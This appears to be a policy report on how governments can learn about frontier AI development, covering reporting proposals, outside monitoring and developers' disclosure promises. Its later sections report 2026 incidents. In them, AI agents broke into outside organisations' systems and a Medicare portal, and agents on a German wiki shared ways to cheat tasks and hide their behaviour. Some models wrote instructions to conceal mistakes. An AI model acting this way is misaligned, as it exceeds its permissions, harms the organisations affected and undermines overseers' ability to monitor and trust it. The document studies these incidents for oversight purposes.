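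Developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting to sell a product that works. But the calculation supports Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that companies obliged to report alarming results would run fewer tests. A duty to report must therefore come with a duty to test. If officials can check that every company has run the test, p rises to 1 and no company can plead ignorance. The law would also have to specify which tests count, or a company could choose an easy one.

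A draft bill that Anthropic circulated among members of Congress in October 2026 would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they found and submit the models to independent evaluation, a spokesperson told AFP (carried by The Straits Times). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) lists among the duties public reports on new models and reports of major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but no regular updates on models in development. The draft would therefore do more to make companies test their models than to give the government earlier warning of risks.

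### Quarterly reports on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed something closer to a true progress update. Its blueprint would require the largest developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, meaning how much of the work of building new models existing models do. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, presented the blueprint as a response to cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

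The group had three reasons for singling out research automation. It could make every other danger develop faster, perhaps too fast for regulators to revise their standards in time. People may also supervise the research less as AI does more of it, so a government that waits will find it harder to set up good reporting. Finally, experts disagree about whether automated research will lead to runaway progress or stall, and companies hold the evidence that could settle this and have reasons to keep it private.

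The blueprint bases its timetable on SEC reporting rules. Listed American companies file a quarterly report, the 10-Q, and a shorter 8-K when something important happens in between. AI developers would likewise file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research is automated. If a company found on a Monday in February that its AI agents could run whole series of experiments without help, officials would learn of it by that Friday instead of in the spring.

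Congress would set the broad categories of information companies must report, and a regulator would choose the exact measures. Companies would mainly report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use while working on their own. They could supplement these with estimates that are harder to verify, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI replaced. They would also report how often people check the AI systems' results.

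A company might report in one quarter that AI systems working alone used 20% of its research compute and that staff checked one in ten of their outputs. If the next quarter's figures were 40% and one in fifty, officials could see that supervision was decreasing as automation grew, although the figures wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. Regulators would also test whether human oversight is meaningful, in part by checking whether supervisors can step in before anyone uses an output in further research and whether outputs arrive too fast to check properly.

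Most of this would stay secret. The public would get summaries of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considered less commercially sensitive. The government would also publish combined figures once a year. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

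The blueprint also deals with the problem in Dye's model. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Government teams would also test the models, and separate examiners would inspect the developer's practices and could discover that it had skipped an evaluation. These rules would cover internal use as well as public releases, so a developer couldn't avoid them by keeping a model in-house. This would require many more skilled officials than CAISI had in 2026.

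The quarterly filings are narrow. If a model became much better at designing a pathogen while research automation stayed the same, the filings wouldn't reveal it. Officials would have to learn about it from the company's evaluations or their own tests.

Interest in the subject grew during 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research. This suggests that some of the people doing the work want the government to be more involved, though it isn't an endorsement of quarterly filings. A federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers by late October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered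 the group's ideas on disclosure.

### Cost, competition and timing

Writing reports and having lawyers review them could be a serious burden for a small company. Supporters of mandatory reporting usually respond by proposing to exempt small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that have started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach the computing threshold. A covered company would already have much of the information it had to report. If it hired ten people to write the reports at $300,000 each (an invented figure), it would spend $3 million a year, or 3% of the minimum training spending.

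A bill from three members of the House of Representatives would instead have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for foundation models. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that small and new businesses would get official guidance, a three-month grace period and meetings with a technically qualified adviser. These measures would help with the paperwork but not remove it. The reply to the cost objection is weaker for broad schemes like this one or Recommendation 16 than for a confidential report from a handful of very large companies.

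Another worry is that reporting rules would protect market leaders, which can afford compliance staff and have the expertise that officials draw on when writing the rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted mandatory reporting but warned against tailoring regulation too closely to the needs of incumbents. Supporters answer that a high threshold puts the burden on incumbents. According to Baker Botts, the framework on which Anthropic based its bill would apply only to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

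This reply is more convincing for a start-up than for a company about to cross the threshold, which would take on new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. It also matters who writes the requirements. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so a large developer would benefit from it as well as take on duties. However, reporting is less of a barrier than licensing because a newcomer doesn't have to wait for permission to launch a product.

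The British government's objection in 2023 was that rigid rules might soon be out of date. This concern has some merit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so a fixed compute threshold could soon miss dangerous models. Choosing the right threshold is a separate problem, but legislators can at least let a regulator update it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and that the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

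Anderljung and colleagues recognised the dangers of both overregulating and moving too slowly. Their view of reporting suggests a better answer to the timing objection, since reports would give a government some of the evidence it needs to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. A government that waits for that evidence before requiring any reports could wait a long time. Barnett argues more generally that governments may not recognise when they can no longer restrain AI, and should therefore act early. His argument supports mandatory reporting only if the reports help officials to act, which his paper doesn't try to show.

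Donald Trump raised a different objection in September 2026, saying that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools. At the time, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such a power would be useful once officials suspected something. For horizon scanning, it has the same weakness as an investigation under existing law, because somebody has to know enough to ask, whereas scheduled updates arrive without a request.

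### What experts expected in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on which measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as chemical and biological weapons. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures and could also pick the ten they thought would work best together.

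Between 70% and 91% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and security threats would be effective. The researchers included near misses in their description of this measure. Several respondents compared it to reporting systems in aviation, though one warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

The survey also covered the registration of large training runs with the state before they begin, which is much closer to a progress update. A developer might describe the planned compute, data, training methods and safety procedures. Uuk and colleagues identified eight priority measures based on their ratings and how often experts chose them, and registration was not among the eight. The results therefore support incident reports more than advance notice of training.

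The survey gathered opinions about what would work and didn't measure the effect of any reporting scheme. Only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The researchers cautioned that rating a measure as effective was not the same as supporting its adoption, since they hadn't asked respondents to weigh the costs. They had also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Several respondents objected that these were significant "ifs".

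## How much can outside researchers see?

Governments would have much less need for reports from AI companies if academics and independent organisations could use public information to work out what developers know. Outsiders already do a lot of this work. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed seven AI monitoring projects run by investors, non-profits, a university, a forecasting company and the European Commission. These projects compare many firms and countries and cover subjects that a developer's report to a government would probably leave out, such as legislation, investment and jobs.

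Outsiders have also found harms that companies had missed or kept quiet about. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes how the Gender Shades project tested facial recognition products from IBM, Microsoft and other companies in 2018 and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. The project built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, and a year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems itself and found similar problems. Published methods made these tests possible, and nobody needed a company's permission because the products were already on sale.

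More recent research of this kind examines deception. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the non-profit AI research institute Epoch AI, reports that American adults identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing.

### Where the monitors get their data

Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report on research, investment, policy and the effects of AI on society. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the index's staff take data on jobs and skills from LinkedIn and other organisations, collect test scores from published papers, and search the websites of 25 legislatures for the words "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They publish the raw data, so anyone can check their conclusions. But they can't include test scores that companies haven't published,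 and new developments may not appear until the next year's edition. The index also cites Epoch AI, so it can be missing information that Epoch doesn't have.

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems have caused harm or failed. Members of the public submit reports, often based on news stories, and editors decide which to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the database useful for spotting patterns of failure, but expected it to favour dramatic public failures over minor flaws that affect many people. An accident inside a company will appear only if somebody makes it public. Outsiders learn more when they are the target. Epoch, for example, published its own account of AI agents that probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's test in October 2026.

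Metaculus, the forecasting company in the survey, asks users to predict AI events and combines their answers. A sudden change in the combined forecast can alert officials to news they have missed. However, an earlier analysis found that its forecasters tended to expect AI developments too soon and were overconfident on numerical questions.

Several of these projects depend on volunteers or on small organisations that may not last. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to support outside monitors but not depend on them, partly because developers decide how much information the monitors get.

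### Estimating training compute

Epoch's database of AI models comes closest to supplying what a progress update would contain, because it records training compute. Outsiders can estimate compute very well when a developer publishes enough detail, as Epoch AI shows with Meta's Llama 2. Meta disclosed that the model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that it had trained it once on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to learn from it. So:

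6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta also disclosed that training had taken 1.72 million hours of chip use. Each chip can perform about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch assumed that Meta achieved 40% of this in practice:

1.72 million × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two answers differ by only about 9%. But few developers publish this much. In November 2026 Epoch had training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. It knew the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%.

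Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts training compute estimates by reliability. Epoch is 90% sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, which is too wide to show whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

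If a company publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from how much compute other models needed to do equally well on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Many of the most capable models are now "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering a question. Epoch doesn't use the method for these models because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute.

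This leaves very little reliable information about the closed models of 2026. In November of that year, Epoch listed 33 models that it thought were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and the newest dated from mid-2025. Eight of the 33 had no numerical estimate, and Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold. Only two had figures above 10²⁶ FLOP, although Epoch had projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Secrecy may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch may have been slow to update the list. It also omitted xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch elsewhere called the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

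Some people have still tried to estimate how much computation was used to train the newer models. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the internet forum LessWrong, gives an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It assumes that chips capable of 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed, which gives roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷. If Anthropic had trained for two months at 30%, the total would be half as large. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, also gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is "probably Mythos 5", but this may be the same guess repeated. Officials could use these figures as a rough guide to scale, but not to check a company's report.

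Even a perfect estimate of the compute used in a final training run would miss most of a developer's work, because companies also use large amounts of compute on experiments (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. An official who tracked only final runs might have thought that OpenAI was slowing down.

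### Less to work with

Researchers at Stanford and other universities also measure how much companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index checks each developer against 100 indicators, covering how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition ranked ten companies, and the best scored between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies disclosed the least about training data and compute.

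Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't have lowered Meta's own score, but the stricter indicators could account for part of the drop.

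The low scores matter more than the exact size of the fall. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, and found no common pressure across the industry. But the index counts only public information, so a developer could score badly and still tell a government a great deal in confidence.

### Testing models after release

Outsiders can also test models directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Epoch collects results from more than 40 benchmarks, or sets of standard tests, and combines scores into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index lets researchers follow progress across companies that report different results.

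A benchmark covers a fixed set of tasks, but people also want to know how models perform on other tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a high score can also overstate ability because the test questions may have been in the training data. For horizon scanning, benchmarks that understate ability are more worrying. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and that researchers are still at an early stage in working out which threats to test for. A benchmark also can't measure further improvement once models get nearly every question right.

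Outside testers usually get the same version of a model as any other customer, with its safeguards on. They can get deeper access only if the developer agrees, as OpenAI has with METR and Apollo Research. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited a survey in which almost all auditors of algorithms said the biggest obstacles were companies' reluctance to take part and auditors' lack of power to make them. Nondisclosure agreements also often prevented auditors from publishing what they found.

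Funding can create a similar dependence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. A government would want to know about such an arrangement before using the scores as independent evidence, though it doesn't mean that Epoch's results are wrong.

All of this testing also comes too late for advance warning, since outsiders usually can't start until the public has the model.

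### Could governments do the measuring?

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that officials would be watching. The two pointed out that governments constantly measure inflation and traffic, but mostly learned about AI by convening experts now and then, which was too slow. They wanted repeated measurements so that officials could see, for instance, whether AI was improving faster at attacking computer systems than at defending them.

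They argued for keeping this work inside government because officials could then choose measurements that fit the decisions they had to make, and reuse the same tools when their needs changed. The staff would also learn enough about the technology to advise other departments. Universities and companies could do some of the work under contract, as long as the government set the aims and kept the main datasets. They recognised that a measurement team might produce information that nobody used, so they suggested starting with small projects for which a particular group of policymakers had already shown a need.

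Without such a system, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, and surprised politicians would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Companies would also fund monitoring that served their own interests. Two years later, Mulani and Whittlestone described the British reaction to ChatGPT in much the same way, but this only weakly confirms the prediction because Whittlestone co-wrote both papers.

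The plan would have solved only part of the problem. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should not seek privileged access to company information, and should generally study what an ordinary customer could get. They allowed that companies might share some security information in confidence. They suggested getting training compute figures from published papers, which was more realistic in 2021 than after OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4. A well-funded government team could run better tests for longer than a small non-profit, but under these rules it couldn't test an unreleased model.

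Governments have some sources that private researchers lack. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that they use financial reports, import duties and export controls to track computing power, and add unpublished incidents from existing regulators to a national database. Customs records might show that a company had bought 100,000 chips, but they wouldn't show what it had trained on them.

### Signs that outsiders can find alone

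Outside researchers are best at spotting things that are too big to hide, such as data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how the institute uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how large data centres are and when they will open. The largest can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a researcher may notice one long before anyone trains a model there. The method also works in countries whose companies British or American law couldn't compel to report. For example, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

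*Largest AI Data Center* estimates that Epoch's data covered 26% of global AI computing capacity in March 2026, but adds that there are unlikely to be many sites larger than those already identified. The data is therefore reasonably good for finding the biggest projects, but poor for detecting a company that spreads its work across many smaller sites.

Outside researchers find it harder to tell who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers estimates for five leading developers. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, these estimates could change by 10–25% depending on how companies account for compute that partners use to run their models. That error is small next to the growth in spending. Epoch calculated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million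 in all of 2023.

| Warning sign | What outsiders can learn without the developer's help |
|---|---|
| A company is building far more computing capacity | Its approximate size, often before it opens |
| Published research or an open-weight model makes a dangerous task easier | A lot, because they can read the paper or run the model |
| A product treats some groups unfairly or deceives people | A lot, once it is on sale |
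| A new closed model is much more capable | Something, but only after release and usually with safeguards on |
| A company has begun a large training run | Usually nothing, unless it announces the run |
| A model in internal use has a dangerous ability | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| A company's safety test nearly caused serious harm | Usually nothing, unless the test affected someone outside |

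What outside researchers can learn about a model depends heavily on what its developer announces. Epoch could estimate the compute of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while it was still in training because Meta had already published the model's size and the amount of training data. Without that information, satellite images would have shown the data centre but not the model. Barnett warns that if officials have no view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. Outside researchers could tell officials which companies had enough computing power to train such a model, but officials would then have to ask those companies what they were training.

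## Have developers kept their promises to inform governments?

If officials can learn what a company is training only by asking, it matters whether developers have kept their promises to inform governments. Researchers have checked several of these promises against public evidence. Then, in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' systems or misused public websites, and their developers had to decide whom to tell and when.

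### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment, close to what a horizon scanner would ask for, was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

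In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by 31 December 2024. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published, not leaks or press reports. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

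The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30, and Apple did worst, with four. The four indicators on information sharing produced very different results:

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) |
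| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 | For Amazon and Anthropic, membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | Agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test models |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the last indicator. Wang and colleagues didn't give credit for testifying to Congress, selling AI to the government or responding to an investigation. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment by publishing information about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted that as public reporting instead.

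Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the study can miss what companies share in confidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and added that companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government.

The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for signing agreements that gave officials access to models. This shows that a channel existed, but not whether the companies used it to report a worrying capability that officials hadn't found for themselves. Similarly, a company can belong to an industry forum but share very little there.

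Some of the 16 companies had little to report. Salesforce and Palantir, for example, are not known for training frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are a fairer group to judge. Two of those six satisfied the government indicator, a better rate than two of 16. Google was not one of the two, although it had publicly promised the British government early access to its models in 2023.

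The paper has at least one scoring error. It gives the average score for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference arises because the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the tables. The error doesn't affect the scores for information sharing.

An earlier investigation reached a similar conclusion by a different method. A year after the first seven companies signed, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had taken some technical steps, such as testing their models for dangers, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing. Her method let companies mention things they hadn't published, but it relied on their own brief answers.

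The wording of the promise makes it very hard to break. A company that has attended a single meeting can claim to be "working toward" sharing information. The White House set no deadline, didn't say which capabilities were dangerous enough to mention, and created no system for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report, for instance six months after making commitments, on what they had done about each one. Anthropic already had a web page listing its actions alongside its commitments, which the researchers praised but didn't accept as proof that it had met every commitment.

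### What companies put in writing

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies publicly promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how a developer will identify and manage severe risks from its models. This promise is easy to check, and a substantial minority of the companies broke it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six.

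Stelling and her co-authors, from the research group SaferAI, rated the 12 frameworks that existed on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework didn't mention the subject) to 100%, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One of two researchers gave the first score on each criterion, and two others reviewed it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

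These totals are low partly because the researchers set a high standard. A company that copied the best part of every competitor's framework would still have scored only 54%.

One criterion covered sharing information with other companies and governments. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Amazon scored 75% and Google DeepMind 50%, but seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which the researchers disclosed.) The differences came from how precisely each company described what it would tell officials:

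- Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its standard safeguards.
- G42 promised to give the UAE government more detailed information than it gave the public.
- Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety.
- OpenAI mentioned working with government but didn't specify what it would share, and scored 10%.

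OpenAI received full marks for information sharing in the White House study, which gave it credit for an agreement with a government body. This is compatible with the other study's result, which was based on what the company had promised in its framework. OpenAI had given officials a way to test its models, but its framework didn't commit it to telling them anything in particular, so it could have stopped sharing information without violating the framework.

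Companies can also change their frameworks. xAI's draft of February 2025 said the company would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. By August, xAI had changed this to "may notify", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for information sharing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had rated, so its 90% score may not reflect its current promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its standards, competition gives its rivals a commercial reason to do the same.

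The most worrying result for horizon scanning is that nine of the 12 companies scored zero for promising to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The frameworks mostly cover familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework without looking for or reporting the unfamiliar risks that horizon scanners most want to hear about.

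The ratings cover only what companies wrote in these documents, and a developer may do more or less to inform officials than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

*AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed what 30 companies had published. It found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. The review comes from AI Imperative 2030, a project of the American Security Project, a think tank. AI Imperative 2030 campaigns for the United States and its allies to win the AI race, which is a reason to be careful with a comparison that flatters American firms. The review also covers only what companies publish. At least one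 Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has since reported an incident, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, though only months after it happened.

All three studies judge developers mainly by their documents. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how developers behave when they have something embarrassing to report.

### Who knew what, and when

A government can learn of an incident late because the developer noticed it late or waited to report it. The table separates these two causes as far as the public record allows.

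| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government was told | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | Unclear | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
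| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | From May 2026 | Weeks before September | Unclear | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Unclear | 16 July (the attack), late July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

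The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software, is mainly a case of late detection. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI went more than a week without noticing what its agents were doing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It made its role public within about ten days of reaching that conclusion.

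OpenAI was late to disclose its agents' misuse of a German wiki. The agents had turned the little-used site for programmers into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known about the activity for weeks. The company acknowledged it on 5 September, the day after Reuters published the story, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the episode renewed questions about OpenAI's transparency.

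OpenAI later gave two reasons for its silence, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*: it hadn't considered the activity a security incident, and the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported. The first reason might be legally adequate, but the second is a poor reason to withhold information from horizon scanners, who identify trends by seeing events repeat.

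Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the publicly known dates don't show when the company discovered the problem. Its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The company may have noticed the breaches in April and taken months to publish them, or noticed them only in late July and published quickly.

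On 16 September OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected behaviour by its models, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered several of them. By then, OpenAI had known for 114 days about a model that uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The upload happened the previous October, so OpenAI took about seven months to detect it and nearly four more to disclose it. The company had known for 69 days about models that wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes, and for 38 days about a research model that inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries.

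OpenAI published all six reports on the same day, so the most recent discoveries were bound to have the shortest delays. These figures therefore don't show that OpenAI was becoming faster.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The Medicare case has an unusually detailed public record because an Australian senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and messages. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

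Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, and on 10 September the company told the government. So:

total delay = time to detect + time to disclose

83 days = 54 days + 29 days

The split is approximate because OpenAI may have known before 12 August. If it did, detection took less than 54 days and disclosure took more than 29.

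Laws and promises about prompt reporting can mainly shorten the second part of the delay. EU law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches. If OpenAI had told the Australian government within 72 hours of recording the incident, officials would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the event. To cut the first 54 days, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better while they were working.

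Detecting such incidents afterwards is expensive. OpenAI found this one during a review of billions of test and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its records and using about 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a review, and so might not know of any incidents to report.

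OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a reasonable explanation for some delay, since a false alarm wastes officials' time, but the company could have sent a short warning and followed it with details. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company should have told the people affected much sooner, and had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

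The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how OpenAI had reported the incident. The company had emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency that day and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

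Australia's AI Safety Institute also found out on 19 September, apparently because a minister's staffer asked whether anybody had told it. The agency's security chief replied that he had concentrated on fixing the problem. This made sense from his point of view, and an internal briefing had described the incident as low impact. But officials interested in emerging AI risks would have cared more about an agent ignoring its limits during routine research than about the damage to one website. After the information reached the government, it took more than a week to reach the people best placed to see its significance.

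The government was also concerned about publicity, and it was responsible for part of the delay in announcing the breach. On 18 September the same security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Albanese announced the breach in New York the following Wednesday, 13 days after OpenAI's email.

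### OpenAI's new promise

The reports of 16 September came with a new OpenAI policy that is generous on paper. The company now promises to disclose unauthorised actions by its models, attempts to escape oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The policy covers incidents that harmed nobody and applies during development and testing as well as after release, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

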